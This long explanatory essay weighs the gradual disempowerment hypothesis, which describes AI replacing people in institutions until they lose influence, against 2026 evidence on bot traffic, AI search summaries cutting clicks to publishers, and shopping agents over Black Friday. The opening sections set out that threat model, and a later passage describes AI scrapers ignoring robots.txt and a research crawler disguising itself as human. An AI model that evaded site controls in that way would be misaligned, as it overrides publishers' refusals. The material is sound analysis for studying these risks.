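# How far evidence from AI agents on the web applies to work, politics and culture

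## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal on someone's behalf, taking steps such as browsing or paying. By some counts, agents and simpler bots already request more web pages than people do. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare puts the bots' share at 57.5% and says they overtook people in June 2026, while the French security firm Thales says this happened in 2023. No company can observe the whole web, so there is no agreed figure, but there is little doubt that the bots' share is growing.

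According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the institutions that now need them. If the hypothesis is right and machines go on to replace most human readers and shoppers online, the web might offer early evidence of how the same process would affect jobs, elections and music. But the web might also be atypical, because a reader can leave a site with one click, advertisers pay for much of the content, and sending a program to a page costs almost nothing.

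### Six steps from usefulness to influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Earlier writing on AI catastrophe had mostly described a sudden seizure of control, and they asked what could go wrong without one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, governments and cultures currently produce outcomes that people broadly want, though not automatically. They attribute this partly to deliberate action, such as voting or buying from one firm instead of another. Institutions also depend on human labor and thought, so they have to keep people alive, trained and reasonably willing, and those people can refuse to cooperate. A factory manager who wants to dump solvent in a river needs somebody to open the valve, and that person may refuse or call a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues describe this second influence as implicit, and they think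 its importance is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the third step, AI replaces human labor and thought. Once software runs the factory, the valve opens on command. Deliberate control weakens too, since a person without a wage has less to spend and a strike by people whose work nobody needs is not much of a threat. Fourth, some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Fifth, the damage spreads, because a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion, which makes it richer still. Last, if the economy, state and culture all drift this way, the result is catastrophic, because people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

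Competition can cause this even if no AI system wants power. *Position*, the version of the paper for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that decision-makers at all levels face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist eventually lose their place to those who don't.

The argument seems to depend mostly on its third step, the move from "no longer needs people" to "no longer serves them". Some institutions today, such as hospices, serve people whose work nobody needs. A defender of the argument would answer that nurses staff the hospice and taxpayers or relatives fund it, so the dying owe their standing to people whom society does need. That answer is reasonable, but it means present-day examples can't settle the question, because they all come from societies that still depend on human work.

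Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret a new technology and organize around it, sometimes well before it fully arrives, and their reactions can redirect it. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail.

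The charge is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance. *Position* discusses whether people would notice and coordinate, and says the attempt could fail because they would be trying to protect their economic power with political and cultural tools that the same companies are reshaping. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would succeed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, is fairly optimistic on this point because a slow harm, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to study it and respond.

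Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowerment" for two different outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, but their share of wealth and influence falls and they control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, their wealth and influence shrink in absolute terms, and in the worst case they lose even the means to feed themselves.

People can grow richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose the human part of an economy starts at 100 and grows 1% a year, while a machine-run part starts at 5 and grows 20% a year. After thirty years, the human part has reached about 135 and the machine part about 1,187. People are a third better off, but their share has fallen from 95% to 10%. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a roughly similar future, in which a relatively stagnant human economy keeps running beside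 a booming and increasingly self-contained one. Inequality among people might even decline. Absolute disempowerment would require something more, such as the machine economy outbidding people for land and energy.

Bot counts are relative in this sense, because bots can make more than half of all page requests while people read as much as before.

### Decoupling and the five roles

From here on, "decoupling" means that an activity continues or grows while depending less on people as workers, payers, audience or deciders. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of an extreme form, a "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity grows explosively while people lose control. Milder forms are easier to find, and complete decoupling may not make sense for an activity that is supposed to be worth something to people. For example, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that a market in which AI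 agents trade with one another needs some contact with the human economy to have value. The paper uses "permeability" to mean how much influence passes between the two, in either direction.

The definition has four roles. Workers carry out the activity and payers fund it. The audience reads, watches or listens. Deciders choose, approve or refuse. Ownership is a fifth role. It differs slightly because an owner can keep collecting profit from an activity that needs nothing from her.

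In far-future scenarios, people tend to lose most of these roles together. In one from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become the main producers and consumers and a majority of the electorate, only a tiny fraction of people still matter as owners, and stock indices no longer track human prosperity. In less distant cases, people may lose one role and keep another. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) describes services that compete for selection by agents instead of clicks from people, so a person may no longer be the audience but still pay the bill. The paper places actual decisions on a continuum from human-led to agent-led.

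People can also lose their role as deciders in a way that is harder to see, as when an official keeps the formal authority to decide but signs whatever the software recommends. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which people keep their votes and formal authority after the real power has moved to automated processes. In this scenario, institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, people get less practice at it, and eventually they can no longer contest the results.

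People who retire, for example, lose their role as workers but keep their other roles. A retired bus driver still pays to ride the bus, looks at the advertisements inside, and votes for the council that sets the routes. Her pension fund may own shares in the bus company.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues, against Kulveit and colleagues, that people without wages could live on income from capital and would still decide which films and songs sold as long as they had money. The notes concede that only a small fraction of people would hold this capital, and whether it would stay in human hands is disputed. Generalizing from the bus driver to a society in which everyone retires at once is also hard, because her pension depends on laws and an economy that other people still run.

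### Six features that vary from one setting to another

Whether the loss of one role leads to the loss of the others probably depends on the setting. Six features seem to matter most, and they can be used to compare settings as different as a news site and a benefits office.

1. Switching costs are the money, time, effort or loss that a person bears in leaving one provider, job or institution for another. Closing a browser tab costs nothing, while emigrating costs a great deal.
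2. Who pays determines whose absence hurts. Advertising on the web sells human attention, as Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, explain, so a site that lives on it loses income when programs do the reading, whereas a subscriber's fee arrives either way.
3. The cost of automating one act is the price of having software make a single visit, trade, decision or delivery. Where it is close to zero, machine activity can multiply even if each act is worth very little.
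4. Legal permission covers licences and other rules that reserve an act for an authorized person. Such rules can keep a human in a role that software could fill.
5. Physical bottlenecks are steps in the material world that nobody can speed up much, such as growing a crop or driving across a city. They limit the whole process, however fast the other steps become.
6. Speed of correction is the time it takes for harm to people to make an institution change, whether through lost sales, appeals, lawsuits, elections or regulation. A shop that loses customers may notice within days, and a government may not face its voters for years.

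The features can work against each other. Easy switching lets people quickly punish a bad provider, which speeds correction, but it also lets an audience leave before anyone has worked out how to replace the lost income.

Bottlenecks needn't be physical, either. Jones (2026) calls them weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In his example, a computer inverts matrices at enormous speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks it quite possible that AI will accelerate economic growth, but that the large gains will come only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. These weak links would also slow decoupling, since the process still needs people for each remaining human step.

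### Two ways to read the web

One position holds that what happens on the web now will happen in other sectors later. Agents reached the web early because everything there is already digital and few rules prevented it. But the pressure to cut costs exists everywhere, and if AI keeps getting cheaper and more capable, barriers in other sectors should fall in turn. People also use the web to look for work, follow politics and find music, so the spreading that Kulveit and colleagues describe in their fifth step could begin there. *Agentic Web* (2025) comes fairly close to this position. It describes agents that produce and consume for one another in a self-sustaining loop, but it does not predict that the rest of society will follow.

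The other position is that the web is a poor guide, because agents spread there for reasons that mostly don't apply elsewhere. Visiting a website is easy to automate and requires no licence. Much of the damage to publishers is lost advertising revenue, which hospitals and courts don't depend on.

Osmonbekov cites an estimate from the research firm PitchBook that agents do only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion in work that people could plausibly hand to them. Both camps can take this as confirmation. To the first, it means the change has barely started. The second will suspect that the other 99% is harder, and PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang gives them some support when he says that agents can't fully take part even in the online economy until somebody solves payments and liability.

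The second camp can also point to software engineering, another field where AI arrived early and met few regulatory barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that the predicted mass layoffs have not come even there. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something that a team will answer for, and they think AI compresses only the execution. A study of 100,000 developers that they cite on their site, AI as Normal Technology, found that agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They reason that other professions are likely to be even better protected.

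This too is an inference from one early sector to the rest, but a safer one, because an effect that doesn't appear where barriers are low is unlikely to appear where they are high. An effect that does appear where barriers are low may not spread further. The argument is weaker about the future, and layoff figures from 2026 can't settle the disagreement there. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even if the technical obstacles disappear, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because, in their account, the firms that gain from replacing people also gain influence over the law.

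### The objection about the starting point

The first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that institutions served people fairly well before AI, which many people would dispute. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and reported in 2014 that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally lost. The American state needed those citizens' work and taxes throughout the period, so an institution's need for people evidently doesn't guarantee that it will serve them.

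Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection in a footnote. They claim only that institutions are aligned with people to some degree and that AI threatens this alignment, not that present institutions are just or fully satisfy anyone. This is a fair reply, but "some degree" is a weaker premise than "fairly aligned", and it leaves open how much alignment there is to lose. A stronger reply might be that being useful gave people bargaining power, even when they bargained badly, and that AI could remove that power.

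The objection matters when comparing an institution before and after AI arrived. If a local newspaper had been losing readers for twenty years before the first agent visited its site, someone comparing 2024 with 2026 would blame AI for a decline that was already under way. Such comparisons can also understate the harm AI does. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refused many claims and took a year to hear appeals, and its averages hardly changed after it automated. That would not show that automation is harmless, or that human staff never protected anybody, because the office may have had little good service left to lose.

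A usable test therefore needs a record of how well the institution served people before it automated, whether that service was improving or getting worse, and how long the institution took to correct mistakes. Ideally, the test would also include a similar institution that did not automate. It must measure participation and service separately, because the claim is that a fall in participation causes a fall in service. Cloudflare's bot count is evidence only about participation, so finding out whether readers are worse off requires examining what they now get to read.

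## News and reference sites: machine readers and lost visits

### From a search to an advertisement

Suppose someone searches Google for how long to boil an egg and clicks through to a recipe site. While the page loads, the site puts its advertising slots up for auction, and software bids on them for advertisers. The winners pay a price per thousand showings, the firms that run the auction keep a cut, and the site gets the rest. The reader pays nothing, and the site covers the cost of the recipe by showing her ads.

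Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, roughly estimate that a publisher earns about one to three cents in ad revenue per page view. From industry benchmarks, they assume that each page has 5.22 ad slots, that 75 to 90% of these are sold at $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand ads, and that the publisher keeps 70% of the money. Multiplying these figures gives $8.99 to $30.81 per thousand page views.

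A machine reader breaks this chain because nobody looks at the ads. In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, summaries that an AI model writes from other sites' pages and that usually appear above the links. Google's software has already read the recipe site, so the woman can read "ten minutes" on Google's page without visiting the site. Overviews link to their sources, but people click those links only about 1% of the times they see an Overview, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

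In the experiment described below, people made 0.62 clicks to outside sites per search without Google's summary and 0.37 with it. Google produced a summary for about 41% of searches, so a million searches would include about 410,000 with a summary. Each of those loses a quarter of a visit on average, for a total of about 102,500 lost visits. At the prices above, which are assumed benchmarks rather than figures from publishers' accounts, those visits would have earned between about $920 and $3,160. This estimate assumes every lost visit was to a page with ads, which makes it too high, but it also leaves out the second pages some visitors would have read, which makes it too low.

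Even a small loss per million searches can hurt a publisher, because its costs barely fall when its audience does. A reporter costs the same whether ten thousand people read her article or six thousand.

### An experiment with hidden summaries

Much of the evidence on AI Overviews comes from comparing traffic before and after they arrived, or searches with and without them. Neither comparison is very reliable, because other things changed over the same period and Google chooses which searches get a summary. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided both problems by assigning people at random to different versions of Google search. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and paid them to install an extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 of them, Google looked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed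 any Overview and moved the links up. For the remaining 295, every search opened in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

When an Overview appeared, clicks on organic results (the unpaid links) fell by 39.8%. This figure comes from the latest revision, of June 2026, which the marketing news site PPC Land describes in detail; the April draft had 38%. Zero-click searches, in which the user follows no link to an outside site, rose from 54% to 73% of the affected searches, a relative increase of 34.5%. Clicks on sponsored links and the number of searches people made didn't change measurably. Sponsored clicks were rare, at around two per hundred affected searches, so the experiment could have missed a small change in them.

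More than half of these searches ended without a click even when there was no AI Overview. AI therefore explains only part of the totals reported in the press, such as the estimate in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* that as much as 68% of American Google searches ended without a click in early 2026. Google was answering questions on its own page well before it used a language model to do so.

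Several checks support the main result. On searches for which Google offered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the extension had no other effect. The researchers told the podcaster Eric Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that they swapped the groups after the two weeks and got consistent results. After clicking, visitors in the two groups stayed about equally long and were about equally likely to leave at once, which counts against Google's argument that Overviews mostly remove visits of little value.

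The finding on satisfaction is harder to interpret. Both groups rated their search experience at about 4 out of 5, and more than 95% of people in each noticed no change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews reduce visits to publishers without measurably improving search. But the survey came at the end of the two weeks, and Agarwal concedes in the podcast that people may have forgotten small conveniences by then. The survey could at least detect a large difference, since people in AI Mode rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. They also clicked less, 0.36 times per search against 0.53 in the ordinary group, but so many of them dropped out or found ways around AI Mode that this comparison is only suggestive.

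The participants were paid volunteers at desktop computers, and people on phones may behave differently. The study also had fewer participants than the 1,500 in its registered plan, but that hardly matters for an effect of this size, because according to the plan, 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points.

### Wikipedia in three languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied the same change from the publisher's side and found a much smaller effect. Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but reached the European Union only in early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while the German and French editions have mostly European readers. They used this difference by matching about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and about 531,000 with their French ones, then tracking each article's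 visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares one group's change with another's. In the German comparison, the average English article got 4,222 search visits a month before May and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. The German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%, and Overviews can't explain that because few German readers had them. If English traffic had also fallen by 10.8%, the average article would have kept about 3,764 visits. The actual number is 5.45% lower, which is the estimated effect of Overviews. Attributing the whole English fall to Overviews would make the effect look about three times as large. The French comparison gives an estimate of 4.82%.

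The calculation assumes that without Overviews the editions would have kept moving in proportion. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how far this assumption could fail before their result no longer held. The result holds if later departures from the pattern were up to 40% of the largest one seen before May (35% for French), so a departure as large as that one could put it in doubt. A third comparison, with Japanese, gives a fall of 16.53%, which they treat only as support for the direction of the effect, since the Japanese audience is quite different and the period shorter. The October 2026 revision should also replace the older figure of a fall of about 15%, which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) cite from the study in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, as do others.

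The two studies' figures, 40% and 5%, differ mostly because they are percentages of different things. The 39.8% applies only to searches that showed an Overview. Across all searches in the experiment, including the 59% without one, the loss is around 16%. The Wikipedia figure is lower still because it covers all readers of the English edition, most of whom live outside the United States. If the whole decline had fallen on American readers, it would amount to about 12 to 14% of their visits, close to the experiment's 16%. This comparison is rough, because Google brought Overviews to Britain and India in August 2024, so some of the loss fell outside the United States, and because Overviews were less common in 2024 than in 2026. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that the experiment's volunteers may have been unusually active searchers, and that other publishers may suffer more than Wikipedia.

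Wikipedia carries no advertising, so lost visits don't reduce its ad revenue, but they could eventually reduce its number of editors. Earlier research suggests that people write and maintain articles partly because others read them. The study doesn't measure the effect on editing.

### Why Reddit gained

Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion groups, seems to have benefited from Google's Overviews. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, followed 105,012 groups from January 2024 to July 2025, comparing those that Overviews can cite with sexually explicit ones that Google's rules exclude. After Overviews spread beyond the United States in August 2024, daily comments in the citable groups rose by 12.0% and the number of commenters by 12.4%, both relative to the excluded ones.

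Their explanation is that the effect depends on what the reader wants. A summary is enough for someone who asks for the capital of France, but someone who asks what it is like to live in Paris may see a summary of a Reddit discussion and want to read the discussion itself. The gains were more than twice as large in groups built around experience and opinion as in groups built around facts. After Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google, that advantage vanished for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of commenters.

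This may not contradict the Wikipedia result, because Zhang and colleagues counted comments, and most people who read a website never comment. Reddit could have gained commenters while losing silent readers. Anything else that affected sexually explicit groups over those months would also distort the comparison. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and Overviews cite it unusually often, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suspect that it gained visibility most publishers can't expect.

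Chatbots also send visitors to some kinds of site more than others. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed American desktop users from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The units aren't quite comparable, since many people use ChatGPT for tasks that never required a website, but the gap remained when the same household was doing similar browsing. The share of referrals going to reference sites was 13 percentage points higher for ChatGPT than for Google, while the share going to ad-supported sites was 27.5 points lower. Reference sites could still lose visits overall, because ChatGPT produced far fewer referrals.

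Even within the web, the same technology drew readers away from an encyclopedia and brought commenters to a forum, and a later interface change undid much of the forum's advantage. A single figure for AI's effect on "the web" would therefore be a poor basis for predictions about hospitals or elections.

### Why nobody agrees on the number of bots

Headlines about machine readers are usually based on bot counts, which vary widely. Cloudflare's figure is 57.5%, while the data company 51Degrees puts AI bots at 13% of visits. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging bots, counted one AI visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of 2025, or about 3%. All three figures may well be correct, even though the highest is more than eighteen times the lowest.

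Cloudflare's page *Bot vs. Human* counts HTTP requests, each a single message asking a server for a page or other file. Its figure covers bots of every kind on Cloudflare's network, most of which have nothing to do with AI answers. 51Degrees counts whole visits, more than 3 billion over the year to May 2026, and its 13% includes only bots that belong to AI companies. It leaves out Google's search crawler because outsiders can't tell whether that crawler is reading pages for ordinary search or for AI (Benjamin 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). TollBit also counts AI visits, but on publishers' sites and for an earlier period.

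Bots' share of a site's traffic can vary widely with the unit counted. Suppose 100 people visit a site in a day and read two pages each, and each page makes their browsers request 50 files, including pictures and scripts. Ten bots also visit, and each requests only the text of 30 pages. Bots then account for 9% of visits, 60% of page requests and 3% of all requests.

Something like this probably explains a discrepancy in Cloudflare's data. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses a different Cloudflare series, covering all requests, in which the bots' share was only 33% in the second quarter of 2026 and 35% in the third. The 57.5% is presumably their share of page requests.

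All these counts miss bots that pass for people. A TollBit white paper describes the growing use of headless browsers, which are ordinary web browsers controlled by software, often run by third parties. These browsers can look just like human visitors in a site's records.

The counts also don't show how many bot visits replace a visit by a particular reader. According to figures from the security firm HUMAN Security in Fortune (2026), traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, but crawlers collecting text to train AI models, which don't replace any particular reader's visit, still made up 67.5% of AI traffic. TollBit's data, summarized in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, suggest a shift. From the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, crawling for training fell by about 15%, while page fetching to answer users' questions rose by about 33%. Human visits rose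 by 1% in the third quarter and fell by 5% in the fourth. AI scraping grew by at least 20% in both quarters, so its growth doesn't reliably indicate how many people have stopped visiting.

### Cheap visits and what publishers did about them

For their study of Overviews, Xu and colleagues built a crawler that ran 55,393 Google searches in 40 days and opened the pages that the summaries cited. It typed each query letter by letter, with random pauses, to look less like a bot. The team of three ran it on Amazon's cloud service, which rents out computers for seconds at a time. If one visit uses two gigabytes of memory for thirty seconds, at an assumed price of $0.00002 per gigabyte-second, it costs about a tenth of a cent, and 55,393 visits cost about $66. A program that fetches only the text, without running a browser, would cost even less. The publisher pays for the bandwidth that these visits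 use. A human page view earns a publisher one to three cents, so even information worth much less than an advertisement can justify sending a bot.

Many sites tried to keep bots out. The traditional method is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit, but compliance is voluntary, and TollBit found that 30% of AI scrapes in late 2025 violated it. Sites have since turned to refusing requests outright. TechnologyChecker reports that they blocked 14% of crawler requests in the third quarter of 2025 and about 37% a year later.

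Blocking Google is harder because it uses the same crawler for its AI and for search, so a publisher that blocks the crawler also drops out of search results. In June 2026 Britain's competition authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features while staying in search. Agarwal and Sen doubt that the order will bring many readers back. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can build the AI Overview from another newspaper's article, and the reader still has no reason to click. Publishers might do better if they all withdrew together, but any one of them would then gain by returning.

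Licensing brings in money that doesn't depend on visits, but it hasn't protected those visits. According to TollBit, the click-through rate from AI tools to sites with AI licensing deals fell from 8.8% to 1.33% over 2025. The 1.33% rate was still above the 0.27% average across TollBit's data, though the sites that get deals are probably ones people were more likely to visit anyway. Small publishers have little bargaining power and may get no offer. Charging crawlers per page would suit them better, and Cloudflare has opened a waiting list for a service that lets any site on its network do so. There is little evidence yet on how much AI companies will pay when another site offers similar facts for free.

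Some publishers shrank or closed. Xu and colleagues note that the travel blog The Planet D shut down after Overviews arrived and its traffic fell by 90%. *Business Insider* cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI can't be responsible for all of that decline, which began before ChatGPT existed and two years before Overviews became standard, though journalists often cite the case as damage from AI.

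### Where the attention went

Readers seem to have lost little so far. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11%. In most of those cases the pages didn't address the claim; they contradicted or conflicted with it in 4.1% of the total. But the cited sites were on average more credible than those on the first page of results. Any harm to readers will more likely come later, when there are fewer new articles to summarize, and this delay makes correction slow. Readers could try another search engine within seconds, though few ever change the default. But they have no reason to do so while the answers remain good, and the publishers that are losing money can't switch for them.

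Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6% of the pages that Overviews cite carry display ads, so a lost click often means lost income for the publisher. Google still sells ads on the results page, beside the summary and sometimes above it. An analysis by the marketing software firm Semrush, which Digiday cites, found ads on 5% of results pages with Overviews in March 2025 and on 26% by October.

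This is a much weaker form of decoupling than the bot counts suggest. People still ask the questions and read the answers, and advertisers still pay to reach them. But human attention has moved from the publisher's page to the search company's, and the advertising income has moved with it. A company that sells egg timers can still reach someone looking up a recipe, but it pays Google, and the recipe site gets nothing. Agents that also do the buying could change that, because advertisers would have little reason to reach readers who no longer choose what to buy.

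## Shopping agents and the 2026 holiday season

Agents that can pay for things became widely available only in the autumn of 2026. Meta introduced its personal agent Muse in September, so the weekend from Black Friday (November 27) to Cyber Monday was the first big test of whether people would let software do their shopping.

A shop has less reason than an ad-funded publisher to worry about visits from AI agents, because it receives the same price whether a person or an agent places the order.

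### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a man writes his own instruction to Muse, asking for waterproof boots in size 9, under $150, delivered by Friday. If he forgets to mention his wide feet, the agent may never ask. In KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026), Emily Pfeiffer, a retail analyst at the research firm Forrester, advises shoppers to treat an agent like a young child who will probably misunderstand.

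Muse then searches by opening a store's ordinary pages and filling in the forms as a person would. Other agents, including ChatGPT, mostly use a commerce protocol, a standard way for a store to give software access to its checkout. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from the fraud-screening company Forter, reports that 80% of agent orders on its network in the week of Black Friday went through ordinary store pages, up from 15% in early September, before Muse.

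The agent compares the boots it finds and picks a pair. It can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Link wallet for AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the agent submits a spending request and gets no payment details until the user approves it. More than a million businesses accept Link directly. For other businesses, Stripe issues a virtual card that works once and only for the approved purchase, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026).

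If the boots leak, the man has to notice and send them back. Stripe offers some protection on eligible purchases, including against accidental damage and later price drops. But a store may hold him responsible for the agent's mistakes. Digiday reports that Target's terms treat anything an agent buys for a shopper as authorized by the shopper.

The man still pays, and formally he still decides. But he approves one pair of boots without seeing the forty others the agent rejected, so the agent has made most of the decision. Spending budgets may eventually replace even that approval. Stripe lists them as a future feature, and OpenAI plans something similar for ChatGPT Wallet, which it opened to a small group of American subscribers in November.

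### What agents bought on Black Friday

Agents placed about $20 million in orders through Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to The New York Times. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compares this with the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025, a ratio of about one dollar to 2,000. Agents' share of Stripe's business is probably somewhat higher, because they can also pay through Stripe without using Link.

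Other counts are small too. The consultancy Bain & Company estimates that agents account for 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found that agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but made well under 1% of purchases, as reported in Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. About 500 of the roughly 320 million Uber rides and orders in the last week of October, or one in 640,000, came through agents, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

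Bain and Forter disagree about how much agents' orders are worth. Bain's two percentages imply that an agent's order is worth about half as much as the average order. Forter found that agents' orders averaged $218, more than twice the $98 average for direct purchases. Forter's customers include travel companies, where agents' orders averaged $509 over the autumn, but agents' orders for physical goods still averaged $249. The two firms must be counting different sets of orders.

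Shopping by agents grew quickly, but from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, and daily agent spending through Link rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November. If agents placed one order in 100,000 in the 2025 peak season, a 197-fold increase would bring them to about one in 500.

Spending by agents through Link was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before. Seufert, the podcaster who interviewed Agarwal and Sen about their search experiment, considers this weak for such a busy day, and Adobe's figures support him. Total online retail spending in the United States rose about 245% between the same two Fridays, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. If the two series are comparable, the agents' share of spending fell by more than 40% on Black Friday. The comparison is rough, because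 travel recently made up over 40% of agent spending through Link, and Black Friday increases travel bookings less than purchases of goods such as televisions.

Few people with access to an agent seem to have bought anything with it. Muse had more than 10 million active users in November, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). At Forter's average of $218 per order, $20 million is about 92,000 orders. Even if a different Muse user had placed each one, fewer than 1% of Muse's users would have bought something through Link that weekend.

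Reluctance explains part of this. In Accertify's survey, 73% of consumers said they weren't ready to give an agent their card details. This caution seems reasonable, since only 57% of purchases suited the user's stated needs when Visa had 22 agents make 15 purchases each. Some people also enjoy shopping. But the technology is about three months old, many stores don't allow it, and more than half of the people who bought something through Link's agent wallet later bought something through it again. One holiday season isn't enough to tell whether the other 99% are refusing to use agents or just haven't tried them yet.

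### Influenced, referred and completed sales

Salesforce, which sells software to online retailers, predicted that AI would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in worldwide online sales during Cyber Week, or about 21%. That is nearly 3,800 times the amount that agents spent through Link. Link is only one wallet, but most of the gap exists because Salesforce's figure covers all sales that AI influences, not just purchases that agents make.

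If a woman asks ChatGPT which blenders are quiet and buys one two days later from a store she already uses, her purchase is an AI-influenced sale because AI played some part in it. If she instead clicks a link in ChatGPT's answer and buys the blender on the page that opens, it is also a referred sale. A sale is completed by an agent only if the agent places the order for her. Completed sales are a very small subset of influenced sales.

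In KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, Caila Schwartz, who studies shoppers at Salesforce, cites company survey figures showing that one in five shoppers now starts in an AI tool, but only about 8% have ever used an agent to buy something. A sale influenced by AI is also not necessarily an extra sale, since the shopper might have bought the item anyway. Salesforce made a similar claim in 2025, that its agents had influenced 20% of orders, and TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) found little outside data to support it.

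Referrals are easier to measure because the store can see where a visitor came from. They are growing quickly, but Bain found that AI assistants still account for less than 1% of visits to online stores. According to Adobe data cited by Digiday, people who arrived from AI tools were 9% less likely to buy than other visitors in August 2025, but 90% more likely in September 2026. The commerce analyst Andrew Lipsman suggests in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) that people use AI to make up their minds and then go to the store to buy. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI is good at selling.

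Forecasts also mix up these categories. Bain expects "agentic commerce" in the United States to reach $300 billion to $500 billion by 2030, but Digital Commerce 360 (2025) notes that Bain's definition includes sales that agents merely initiate or influence. Another forecast, which Digiday attributes to the research firm eMarketer, has sales completed by agents rising from $1.44 billion in 2026 to $1.76 billion in 2028 and then to $2.17 trillion in 2030, a more than thousandfold increase in the last two years. The figures should probably all be in trillions and describe all American online retail, in which case the series contains no estimate of agent purchases. Growth would then be 11% a year, which is plausible for a mature market. The 2030 figure would also be close to the total of about $2 trillion implied by Bain's forecast, which Bain equates to 15% to 25% of online sales.

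### What agents choose in experiments

Because there are so few real purchases to study, most of the evidence on how agents choose comes from simulated stores. Allouah and colleagues (2025) built one, called ACES, for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. An agent sees a page of products, such as mousepads or toilet paper, and has to buy one. They randomly varied features such as the products' positions, badges, prices and ratings, and recorded thousands of choices by each of three models.

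An "Overall Pick" badge multiplies the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 will buy a product by an estimated 2.89. A product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises these to 2.89 to 9, a probability of 24.3%. The table gives the same calculation for other features and models.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance of selection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
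|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but a product's position on the page also strongly affected their choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of only about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce this bias, and it remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

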